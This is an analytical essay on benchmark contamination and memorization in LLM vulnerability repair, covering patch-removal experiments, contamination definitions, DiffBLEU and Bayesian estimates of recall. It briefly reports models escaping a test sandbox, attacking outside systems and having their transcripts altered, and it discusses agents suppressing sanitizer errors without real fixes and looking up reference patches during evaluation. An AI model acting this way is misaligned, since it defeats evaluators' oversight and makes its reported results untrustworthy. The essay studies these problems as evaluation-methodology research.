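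The 5 points measure how much the first model needed the developer patch. They put no useful upper limit on how often it used the patch, since it might have copied the patch in most of its successful attempts and still have reached 75% without it.

If the 80% is an average over 100 different vulnerabilities instead of repeated attempts at one, a loss of 5 points could mean that the model fixes five of them only from memory and the rest without any help from their patches, or that every patch helps slightly. The average does not distinguish these two cases.

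Measuring such a small difference takes many attempts. With 100 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 75% is about 6 points, so chance could easily produce a 5-point gap. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 3,500 attempts per model. Ideally the researchers would also train several models for each row, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

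### What counts as removing the patch

The example assumes that it is clear what "everything except the developer patch" means. For the eCryptfs overflow, researchers could draw the line in several places:

1. They could remove only Hicks's commit. Later Linux releases would still contain the repaired function as ordinary code, as would backports and forks.
2. They could remove every copy of the repaired function. The advisory and the bug thread might still describe the missing check in enough detail to rebuild it.
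3. They could remove those descriptions as well. The sister patch, which made a similar repair for another packet type, would remain.
4. They could remove every length check that guards a copy. That would take out the pattern itself, along with a great deal of ordinary C.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows how much this choice can matter. Ken Liu (not the Liu whose team sorted the 3,816 patches), Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They looked for 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, and found about 150,000 for their 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted these sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and ran the test again.

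When they deleted only exact matches, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences. For every such sequence they checked, the data still contained near-duplicates that the filter had missed because of small differences. Their strictest filter deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. After that, the models could still complete about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

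A model can complete a text that was removed from its training data, usually because close copies remain. Security patches are especially likely to have such copies because maintainers backport them. Removing one commit and finding no drop in performance therefore shows very little about recall.

Ken Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, using texts too recent for the models to have seen. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, for example by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on those copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Few patches have hundreds of copies, but a backport with a couple of renamed variables is far closer to the original than those damaged texts.

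Deleting exact matches left 99.95% of the training data, whereas the stricter five-token filter left only 69%. A model trained on so much less data may be worse for reasons unrelated to the deleted text. The same problem would affect the third row of the invented example, because a model that has never seen a length check has also missed a lot of other C code. A fairer comparison would delete an equal amount of unrelated code from the other models' training data.

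What counts as one patch depends on the claim. In a small validation experiment, Tiwari and colleagues removed a phrase only where it followed one passage and left it everywhere else, because they were studying the link between the two. Ken Liu and colleagues suggest that a unit of data could be a group of similar sequences. For specific recall, the sensible unit seems to be the patch with all its backports and forks, plus any text that describes the change closely enough to rebuild it. Other projects' fixes should stay in the training data, since a model can learn the general pattern from them. The eCryptfs sister patch is a borderline case. It repairs different code, so it is another example of the pattern, but it could supply much of the same wording.

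The boundary between recalling one patch and applying a general pattern is also blurred in real training data. Meeus and colleagues counted how many functions in the training data resembled each target in meaning but not in wording. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in different words had 83 such counterparts on average, compared with about 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The researchers call this memorization of the function's logic, but it could equally be learning from dozens of similar functions, which is close to what pattern application means.

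### When the patch and the pattern overlap

An outcome is overdetermined if either of two causes would have been enough to produce it. Many easy repairs are probably overdetermined because the model has both retained the developer patch and learned the general fix pattern. It would still succeed if researchers removed either one.

Suppose the invented example has a fourth row, in which a model trained on the developer patch, but on no other example of the pattern, succeeds 78% of the time. Starting from 10%, the patch alone adds 68 points and the other examples alone add 65. Together they add only 70, so the two contributions overlap almost completely. The earlier split of 5 points for the patch and 65 for the other examples came from removing the patch first. If the researchers remove the other examples first, those examples get 2 points (80 − 78) and the patch gets 68.

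The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the two orders and gives 36.5 points to the patch and 33.5 to the pattern. This divides the credit fairly, but it does not show which one the model used when it wrote a particular fix. The figure of 5 is still the right answer to the narrower question of how much worse the model would do if it had learned everything else but had never been trained on this patch.

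Copies of one patch can mask each other's effect in the same way. If a patch has ten backports and any one of them would be enough for the model to learn it, removing one changes nothing. Each copy then scores zero on counterfactual memorization, even if the model would fail with all of them removed.

When a flaw is rare, the developer patch may be the only example of its pattern in the training data. The second and third rows of the table would then describe the same model, and recalling the patch could not be separated from knowing the pattern. Feldman's theory holds that when a kind of example is rare, a learner may have to memorize the one instance it has seen to do well on others of that kind. A model that memorized such a patch would get a high counterfactual score, and it might also be able to fix the same flaw in a program it had never seen.

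## Which prior knowledge invalidates a test score

Showing that a model remembered a patch does not settle whether its score is misleading, because the same memory may help it repair new flaws. Researchers call a score contaminated when earlier exposure to the test material has invalidated it, but they disagree about when that happens. Some say any exposure invalidates a score, some say exposure matters only if it changes the result, and others say it depends on what the score's publisher claims to have measured.

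### Exposure, effect and claim

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which models fix ordinary bugs in Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped publishing scores on it. The company says developers must never train a model on the problems and solutions they will test it on, and compares doing so to a teacher handing out an exam and its answers in advance. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, makes the same comparison and calls the ban on training on test data the cardinal rule of experiments in the field. Even if a student sees the exam by accident, the teacher learns nothing from a high mark.

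Under this rule, no one has to measure the effect of the exposure. However, developers often do not show whether they followed the rule. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of 23 had published results on public tests without adequately reporting how much of the test data was in the training data.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, argue that some exposure is almost guaranteed when a model trains on much of the internet, so exposure alone means little. They define contamination by its effect, as a score that is higher than the model's performance on similar material would predict. For a model M, an original benchmark D and a similar reference benchmark:

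```
S_D(M) - H( S_ref(M) ) > δ
```

S is a score, and H converts a score on the reference benchmark into the score that comparable models get on the original. In an illustrative example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 72% on the original. Other models that score 60% on the reference get about 37% on the original, so this model's excess is 35 points.

Exposure to test material during training can be extensive but have almost no effect on the score. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had similar text in the training data, with virtually no effect on the score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) judges methods of detecting contamination by whether they flag exposure that changes performance.

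The ConStat definition is weak in one respect, because it compares a model with other models. If every model has memorized the same patches, H includes the advantage and no model appears contaminated. This could realistically happen with well-known bugs. OpenAI probed three models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of exposure on bug fixing more directly in *BenchChecker*. They counted a patch as seen if the project appeared to be in a model's training data and the patch was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. Then they removed the tasks with seen patches from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores. The relative drop in score was 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for models from 2025.

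Even 5.2% probably overstates the effect. The leading entry solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the 174 unseen tasks that remained. Bugs that take a programmer one to four hours made up 14% of the remaining set, up from 8%. If the entry had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, its score would still have fallen to 76.3%, so more than half of the drop comes from the harder mix. Most of the unseen tasks also have fixes that later disappeared from the code, which may make them unusual in other ways. On the one-to-four-hour bugs, the success rates of all ten leading entries fell by at least a fifth, though only 21 or 25 such bugs remained.

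Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, hold that prior access to test material contaminates a score only if it lets the system reach that score by some means other than the ability the score is reported to measure. If a model recalled a patch but would have written a working fix anyway, its success is fair evidence that it can fix such flaws but poor evidence that it can diagnose them from the code alone.

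This last view seems the most sensible because it ties the verdict to how readers will use the score. It is also the hardest to apply. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check what 41 documents disclosed about such threats, and the coders agreed poorly. Their median agreement score was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed mostly about when a question applied.

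### The argument for counting fix patterns as ability

If the claim decides, then someone who knows the standard fixes has an unfair advantage only under some claims. The argument that pattern knowledge is legitimate runs like this:

1. People use a repair score to predict how often a system will fix flaws that nobody has fixed yet.
2. When such a flaw turns up, the model will still know the general fix patterns, and they will still be useful.
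3. The patch for an old flaw will mostly be useless for the new one.
4. So knowing the patterns is part of the ability that the score should measure, and remembering the test's own patches is not.

The first premise holds for anyone who has software to defend, but a researcher may instead use a score to learn whether a model can work out the cause of an unfamiliar flaw. Shen and colleagues have a similar aim in mind when they contrast extracting memorized knowledge with analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that for many abilities the process matters as much as the answer, and that remembering closely related information can then undermine a result. A widely taught bounds check is an example of such information. The argument therefore justifies pattern knowledge when a score is used as a forecast, but it doesn't settle whether that knowledge is acceptable in a test of reasoning.

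The model will almost certainly still know the general fix patterns, because training data repeats them constantly. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the advantage from test questions seen 12 times in training could fade to insignificance. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of 144 repetitions was still measurable after a long stretch of further training. A single patch with a few backports is near the low end of that range, while the basic length check appears far more than 144 times in public code and textbooks. A model therefore forgets individual patches much faster than general patterns.

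The patterns are less certain to remain useful. Programmers keep making the same mistakes, as the steady flow of new out-of-bounds writes shows. But if automated systems fix the flaws that have textbook solutions, the remaining flaws may require more knowledge of the project, and scores on older flaws would then overstate how well a system can repair new ones.

A model that knows a fix pattern must also find where to apply it. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks whose patches they counted as seen but which all ten leading entries failed. In 16 of them, the agents edited the wrong place. If exposure to the actual patch does not guarantee success, neither does knowing the general pattern, so a test that starts from a whole repository still measures a good deal besides knowledge of the pattern.

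The third premise includes the word "mostly" because an old patch is directly useful when another program contains a copy of the same faulty code, or when the original fix was incomplete and someone has to finish it. A model can also learn from an old patch for a rare flaw how to repair the next one, but what it reuses then is the general pattern of the repair. Remembering a patch's arbitrary details can raise a model's score but won't help it repair the next flaw.

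So the argument works for forecasts, provided that the test resembles the future closely enough.

### Tests with too many textbook flaws

A benchmark can fail that condition without leaking anything. Suppose a model fixes 90% of flaws that have a well-taught remedy and 30% of the rest. These numbers are invented, as are the two mixes:

```
benchmark, 80% textbook flaws:   0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%
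real work, 40% textbook flaws:   0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54%
```

The benchmark overstates the model's usefulness by 24 points even though every success was honest.

Benchmark builders select flaws in ways that could cause this. SEC-bench requires each flaw to have an input that makes a sanitizer report an error, which favors memory errors and excludes missing authorization. PatchBench also requires a working fuzzer and a usable set of unit tests. Selection can also make a test harder. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose developer patches lie outside the functions on the crash trace, so PatchBench probably contains fewer easy repairs than ordinary work does.

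Reporting results for each kind of flaw would let readers correct this sampling error by reweighting the results. Angulo and colleagues ask for such a breakdown in their proposed disclosure form. Reweighting fully corrects the invented example, but it assumes that the flaws within each class are about equally hard in the test and in real work. That assumption is doubtful because memory-bounds flaws need many different repairs.

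Angulo and colleagues call a deeper version of this problem distributional contamination. The test items are new, but their structure is so familiar that a model can skip the reasoning the test is supposed to require. Their example is models that do well on new math word problems but often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Similarly, a repair model might reject every index that exceeds its table. It would pass the test on the socket code in `sock_diag` but break tpm2-tss, where the index was valid.

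To detect this, they propose that testers choose in advance changes to the test that leave the required ability the same, and publish scores with and without those changes. A large difference is evidence of the problem, but not proof.

As a forecast, the score of the model with the crude rule is still about right if cases like tpm2-tss are as rare in future code as in the test, and if the test detects the broken behaviour when they occur. The score would mislead only someone who took it as a sign that the model checks which inputs a program should accept.

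### Practice for the kind of task in the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks of the same kind as the test, without using any test item. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) states that this is not malpractice, but shows that it can badly distort comparisons.

They tested 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had the tuning that turns them into assistants, on two well-known benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K sets mathematical word problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and training, they fitted this equation:

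```
A = α · max(0, log C - c) + θ · N + r
```

A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on training, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

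Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than their unpractised versions, gains similar to the newer models' lead. The lead also depended on the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice. On MMLU, switching away from multiple choice removed the lead. The newer models were evidently better at multiple-choice tests but did not know more.

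Unequal training is a serious objection to any ranking of repair systems. One company may have trained its model on thousands of tasks that supply a crash report and a PoC, while another has not. The first model will rank higher even if both could do equally well after the same training.

How much prior practice matters again depends on the claim. Someone who will use a model as it comes benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it, as long as that practice improves repair itself. In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept that direct testing is still useful for judging models that are ready to deploy, but recommend equal practice for measuring what a model can achieve after adaptation. Rankings from direct testing also vary between benchmarks. Zhang (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.52 between pairs of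 24 benchmarks, using 61 models. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a given pair of models in the same order only about three-quarters of the time.

Practice invalidates a test score if it improves only test-taking. In vulnerability repair, a model might learn to stop the sanitizer from reporting an error without fixing the vulnerability. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench changed a function on the crash trace. In the 92 tasks where the developers patched code outside the crash trace, 64% of agent patches still changed a function on the trace and passed the PoC. Training on tests that accept such patches could have encouraged this, but the crash is also the most obvious place to look.

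Equal practice is an imperfect remedy because scores also depend on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four datasets it practised on. They propose a method without a separate dataset. A model trains first on one solved example, then on the test questions without the answers, where it is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on.

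Under direct testing, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After Wang and Heckel's treatment, that lead almost disappeared, but models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage. Specialized training can therefore add real ability as well as familiarity, so a tester cannot assume that a gain comes entirely from either.

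The practice method would be awkward to copy in repair, since it is much harder to judge whether two patches agree than whether two numbers do. A shared set of practice repairs from projects outside the test seems more feasible. Incentives are another reason to tune models equally before the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as competitors who choose how much to train for a benchmark. As benchmarks are run now, this competition has no stable outcome. With equal tuning, it has exactly one under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks models by their underlying quality.

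### Near-equivalents of test items

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies training examples that are worded differently from a test item but have the same solution. It calls these examples semantic duplicates and calls training on them soft contamination. An example counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

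Researchers could search Olmo 3's training data because it is public. They compared test items with all of the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the rest, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

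Next they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The semantic-duplicate rows below use one type of duplicate for each benchmark.

| Benchmark and training | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), before | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
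| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), before | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP (Python exercises), before | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The model improved by 20 points on MuSR items that had no duplicates in its training data, but it did not improve on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. Training on text about similar things did not produce this gain. In a more realistic test, each item had four duplicates among 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from MBPP. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained without duplicates.

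These results suggest that a repair model could learn the quirks of one benchmark and do no better on real flaws. The definition of soft contamination is also broad. A length check in another project could easily be enough for a model to learn the check that eCryptfs needed. If so, the definition covers much of what a programmer would call experience.

The evidence is weaker for code than for story puzzles. MBPP is the closest of the three to program repair, and its gain did carry over to the related benchmark HumanEval, where the score rose almost 12 points. That looks more like learning to program than learning one test, though each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped. The flat result on MuSR's related benchmark is also weak evidence, because Olmo 3 started only slightly above random guessing on it.

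Spiesberger and colleagues respond to the objection that shallow generalization may be good enough, since if developers can train on examples of every common task, it may hardly matter that a model does badly on unfamiliar ones. They accept this but reply that developers should say openly that they have given up separating training and test data, and that covering every familiar case may still differ from handling new ones. Both points seem right for vulnerability repair. Broad coverage is valuable because most flaws are familiar, but an attacker can look for the unfamiliar ones.

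A practical test of whether prior knowledge invalidates a score is how well the gain generalizes, and Dekoninck and colleagues grade contamination this way. They consider it worst when a model fails on reworded versions of the same items, less bad when it fails on new items of the same type, and least bad when it fails only on a different benchmark for the same task. A repair model that still succeeds when variables are renamed, and that also fixes new flaws from the same projects and flaws from other projects, has shown the ability that a forecast depends on, however many similar patches it has seen.

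### Hard cases

Some kinds of prior knowledge are hard to classify even when the score's purpose is clear. In each case, suppose the score is meant to predict how well a model will repair new flaws.

CERT's rule on freed memory uses the libwmf flaw as an example. That page was public before anyone wrote a benchmark that includes libwmf, so keeping the benchmark secret would not stop models from training on the flaw. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists teaching materials and solution write-ups among the indirect routes by which test items reach training data. What a model learned from the page about freed memory should be treated as ordinary competence, but its success on libwmf itself should not count.

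OpenAI describes a similar case from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for one task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Knowing a framework's release notes is normally useful, but here it supplied an arbitrary name from a later version of the code, which nobody fixing a new bug would have. Tests that require such details specifically reward having seen them before. A PoC does not check names, so this way of getting a higher score probably matters less in vulnerability repair.

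A security advisory in the prompt raises a different issue. If it mentions a missing bounds check, every model gets the same help and none has to remember anything. Wu and colleagues found that 21 of the 61 unseen tasks solved by all the leading entries had hints about the solution in the problem description. One suggested raising a `ValueError`, which is what the developers then did. Scores on such tasks are valid for a setting where the person who reports a flaw also suggests a fix, which does happen. But they overstate what a system can do with only a crash report, so testers should publish scores for the two kinds of task separately.

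An agent can also find the developer patch during the test, for example on the web or in the version history supplied with the code. This contaminates a score meant to forecast performance on new flaws, which have no patch to find. Looking up general guidance, such as OWASP's page on parameterized queries, does not contaminate the score, because competent programmers do the same and the guidance will still be available for the next flaw. Switching off the web, as Shen and colleagues did, blocks both kinds of web lookup, so it may slightly understate what an agent could do in normal use.

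Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's builders cannot rule out this kind of leak in advance, because it happens during a run. Testers have to read the logs of each run, and even the logs can be unreliable. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and attacked outside systems, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key or were attacking the program that scored them.

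A new flaw may be a close variant of an old one, as with the two eCryptfs packet parsers. A strict exposure rule would allow a variant in the test if it was found after the training cutoff, even though a model could solve it by adapting the old patch almost line for line. Adapting old patches is legitimate in a forecast if real flaws are often variants of old ones, and the test should then include variants about as often as they occur in practice. A benchmark made up mostly of variants would be as unrepresentative as one made up of textbook flaws.

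To make the variants in PatchBench, Shen and colleagues undid each developer patch in the newest version of the project that allowed it, then renamed variables and rearranged the code until the old patch no longer applied. A model therefore cannot paste the patch in, but it can still remember that the mruby flaw was in the compiler, which is the hardest part of that repair to work out.

A security engineer who takes the same test might remember the libwmf patch from work years ago. An employer would value that memory as a sign of experience but would still leave the question out when comparing candidates. It is fair to treat a model the same way, although a model, unlike the engineer, cannot reliably identify which patches it has seen before.

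## What a close match with the developer's patch proves

Researchers look for recall without inspecting the model itself by comparing its patch with the developer's. Shen and colleagues did this on the 300 SEC-bench tasks before they built PatchBench. About a quarter of the patches that three coding agents wrote closely resembled the developers'. The study labels these patches as memorized, but recall is only one possible cause of the resemblance.

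### How DiffBLEU measures similarity

Ordinary text comparison works badly on patches. A reworded error message lowers the score although the repair is the same, and an added line can match a removed one although they do opposite things. Shen and colleagues therefore designed a score for patches called DiffBLEU:

```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU(Δr, Δc)       + 0.3 · BLEU_w(Δr, Δc)
         + 0.2 · Match_ast(Cr, Cc)  + 0.2 · Match_df(Cr, Cc)
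```

Δr and Δc are the lines that the developer and the agent changed, and Cr and Cc are the relevant code around those lines. Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1:

- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many short token sequences in the agent's patch also occur in the developer's.
- BLEU_w does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `return`.
- Match_ast is the share of syntax subtrees in the agent's version that match the developer's.
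- Match_df is the share of matching data-flow links, which connect the place where a variable gets its value to the places that use it.

Before the comparison, a tokenizer removes comments, replaces literal values with placeholders, and keeps added and removed tokens apart. The study counts a patch as memorized if its score is above 0.75.

The weights determine how much two patches can differ and still score above 0.75. If t is the average of the first two terms and c is the average of the last two, a patch passes when 0.6t + 0.4c > 0.75. With a perfect context score (c = 1), the changed lines need an average of only about 0.58. Two patches to the same function presumably share much of their context, so DiffBLEU partly measures whether the agent edited the same place as the developer.

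### A quarter of the agents' patches

Shen and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the first, they gave the model only the function or structure that the developer patch changed, plus the macros from the header files, and asked for a patch. The model could not open other files or run anything. In the second, the model worked as an agent in the usual SEC-bench setting, where it had the whole repository and could test its patch.

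| Model | Patches above 0.75, model alone | Patches above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | about 11% | about 25% |

Their hypothesis is that agents gather better context, which then brings out more memorized content.

Their example is the OpenEXR patch, where Codex added the same boundary check as the developers. DiffBLEU ignores the extra comment and the different error message, so the main remaining difference is the changed loop bound.

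The example is ambiguous evidence of recall. A model could get the matching parts from the code and a standard pattern. The developers had the most freedom in wording the message, and the two patches word it slightly differently. Such a small difference would favor recall, unless both messages follow the style of others in the file. The loop bound is weak evidence against recall, since it cannot have come from the developer patch.

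### People judged similarity, not memory

To set the threshold, Shen and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 flaws from ARVO. Three security researchers independently judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developer's in control flow, use of variables and statements, and error handling, and the majority judgment became the patch's label. The team used these labels to choose a threshold of 0.75 and checked it on a second sample of 100. In that sample, people judged every patch above the threshold to be similar, and only 1.1% of the patches below it.

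This supports DiffBLEU as a measure of similarity. It is weak evidence that DiffBLEU detects memorization, because nobody knew which of Kimi's patches came from memory. If Kimi had worked out the developers' fix from the code, the researchers would have labelled that patch similar too.

The check is also small. A rate of 1.1% in a sample of 100 means one miss among roughly 90 patches, leaving only about ten above the threshold. Even if all ten were correct, the true error rate among flagged patches could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

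Shen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that these models' training data is not public, and say they aim to raise awareness, not to identify exactly what a model memorized. They add that models can produce very similar patches without reasoning about the root cause. That is plausible, but a similarity score cannot show that the reasoning was missing.

### Why agents might match more often than models alone

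Better context could produce more matches even if the model recalls no patches. An agent that can follow a crash through the repository is more likely to understand the flaw as the developers did. An agent that can test its patch will discard attempts that fail, and working patches probably resemble the developer's more often than broken ones do.

In the table, an average of 25% of the agents' patches match the developer's, compared with 11% of the patches from models alone. This gap could arise just because more of the agents' patches work. Suppose that a quarter of working patches match and broken ones never do. Then the averages would be the same as in the table if nearly all the agents' patches worked but only 44% of the others did. The 44% is invented, but the example shows why a fair comparison would include only patches that stop the PoC.

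In *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw very different models agree on a fix once they had extra information. They tested ten models on bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run as several cooperating processes. One bug, in the coordination service ZooKeeper, corrupted access permissions after a crash. Nine of the ten models failed when they had only the code and a description of the symptom. When the researchers added the permission table as it stood after recovery, all ten succeeded and converged on a precise fix in the function `createNode()`. The simpler explanation is that the table showed the models what was wrong, though it may also have helped some of them remember the original fix.

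An agent might also have looked up the patch online, since Shen and colleagues mention switching off web search only for PatchBench, not for the SEC-bench runs.

Testing a model on flaws fixed after its training cutoff would help separate these explanations, because the share of its patches that still matched the developer's would estimate how often matches occur independently. Shen and colleagues report no such test. SEC-bench may not allow one, because its original 200 flaws were public by 2025 and the models are newer.

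In *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in robot software, three models succeeded in 10 of 33 attempts on bugs whose fixes were probably in their training data and in 20 of 66 attempts on the rest, which is the same rate. But this comparison doesn't measure how similar the models' patches were to the developers', and with so few attempts it could easily miss a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

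### Why matches almost disappeared on PatchBench

On PatchBench, the share of patches above 0.75 fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This drop would be expected if the earlier matches came from memory and the new benchmark made that memory useless. However, the new benchmark also differs in ways that make independent matches rarer.

The right place to edit is harder to find here, because every developer patch is outside the crash trace. About 40% of the agents' patches scored 0, which Shen and colleagues interpret as edits in entirely different places from the reference patch. If the other 60% had matched as often as patches did on SEC-bench, about 15% of all patches would still have been flagged, so location explains only part of the drop. The match rate on the 92 SEC-bench tasks of this type would show how much of the drop it explains.

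The team's changes to the code also affect the comparison, because the reference patches had to follow them. One change swaps operands, which could turn a developer's `if (len > max)` into `if (max < len)`. An agent that worked out the more natural version would then lose points even though its check is equivalent.

Cleaning up the reference patches could also hide recall, because an agent that remembered the original patch, including its unrelated edits, would match the cleaned version less closely. So the lower scores do not prove that agents recalled less.

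According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a difference in scores between an older and a newer benchmark does not isolate the effect of memorization, because the tasks also differ. The near-zero share shows that agents rarely succeed on PatchBench by closely reproducing its reference patches, but it cannot confirm that the earlier 25% came from memory.

### How much a match should change the estimate

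Bayes' rule shows how strongly a match supports recall. Let R mean that the model recalled the patch and M that its patch matches the developer's:

```
                     P(M | R) · P(R)
P(R | M) = -----------------------------------------
           P(M | R) · P(R) + P(M | not R) · P(not R)
```

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before anyone sees the patch, that the model will recall it. Suppose also that recalled patches match 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, as are the chances of a match without recall:

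```
simple flaw, 60% match without recall:   0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42)  = 0.39
unusual fix, 1% match without recall:    0.27 / (0.27 + 0.007) = 0.97
```

The match raises the probability of recall from 30% to only 39% for the simple flaw, but to 97% for the unusual fix, even if the two patches have identical DiffBLEU scores. This is because a match is 1.5 times as likely with recall as without it for the simple flaw, and 90 times as likely for the unusual fix.

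The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate of how likely the model is to have learned the patch in training. This estimate should be higher for a patch that has been in many public copies for years. Evidence of exposure, such as the estimates by Wu and colleagues, could help to set it. If the fix first became public after the training cutoff, the starting estimate is zero, and even a perfect match is not evidence that the model learned the patch in training.

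The same reasoning applies to the 25% average. If r is the share of patches that agents recalled and q is the chance of a match without recall, then:

```
0.25 = 0.9 · r + q · (1 - r)
```

Agents recalled 28% of the patches if q is zero, 19% if q is 10%, and none if q is 25%. The study measured the total on the left but not q, so it cannot determine r. The value of r could exceed 25%, and could be as high as 50% if models often reword what they remember, so that only half of recalled patches match.

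*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes having a model attempt each task several times. Its contamination score combines the attempts' average closeness to the reference patch (weighted 0.5), their similarity to one another (0.3), and how little their closeness to the reference varies (0.2). The paper justifies these weights by argument and does not tune them on data. If a flaw has one obvious repair, a model may write the developer's patch every time and get the maximum score of 1, whether or not it is recalling the patch. Repeated attempts therefore show how predictable the patch is for that model, but not why it is predictable.

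### How often short code and small fixes recur

Two studies from before the era of language models show how often programmers write the same code or make the same edit. Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, compared 6,000 open-source projects, with a total of 420 million lines. They measured how much of each project someone could have assembled from pieces of the others. The medians for C depend heavily on the length of the pieces:

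| Length of piece | Roughly | Found elsewhere, exact text | Found elsewhere, allowing renamed identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 line | 63.3% | 98.3% |
| 20 tokens | 3 lines | 7.8% | 59.5% |
| 35 tokens | 5 lines | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| 77 tokens | 12 lines | 2.0% | 4.5% |

Allowing small differences greatly increases the share of code with a match at intermediate lengths. When Gabel and Su allowed renamed identifiers and up to two other differing tokens, 90.8% of the code had a counterpart at a length of 20 tokens.

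A null check that returns `-ENOMEM` has 11 tokens, so finding the same one in two patches is little evidence of recall. Longer patches are more distinctive. *MemRepair* (2026), a paper on another repair agent, reports that developers changed an average of 10.5 lines to fix the SEC-bench flaws that the agent also fixed. That is about 70 tokens, and an unbroken stretch of code that long is nearly unique, but many patches consist of several short pieces. DiffBLEU uses the same threshold for a two-line patch as for one of sixty lines. If most of the flagged patches are short, the 25% figure is much weaker evidence of recall.

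Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) studied edits instead of finished code in *A Study of Repetitiveness of Code Changes in Software Evolution*. They used 2,841 Java projects with about 400,000 bug-fixing revisions. An edit counted as repeated if another project had made the same change, ignoring local variable names and literal values. They measured size by the height of the syntax tree. Replacing the 1 in `a - 1` with `b` is a change of size 2, and the assignment that contains this expression has size 3.

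In the median project, 65% of bug-fixing edits of size 2 and 42% of those of size 3 also occurred elsewhere. For edits of size 6 or more, the share was usually below 10%. Only 11% of bug-fixing changes to `if` statements had a counterpart in another project, compared with 66% for array accesses. An `if` statement includes the code inside it, so its error handling can make it distinctive even when the condition is common.

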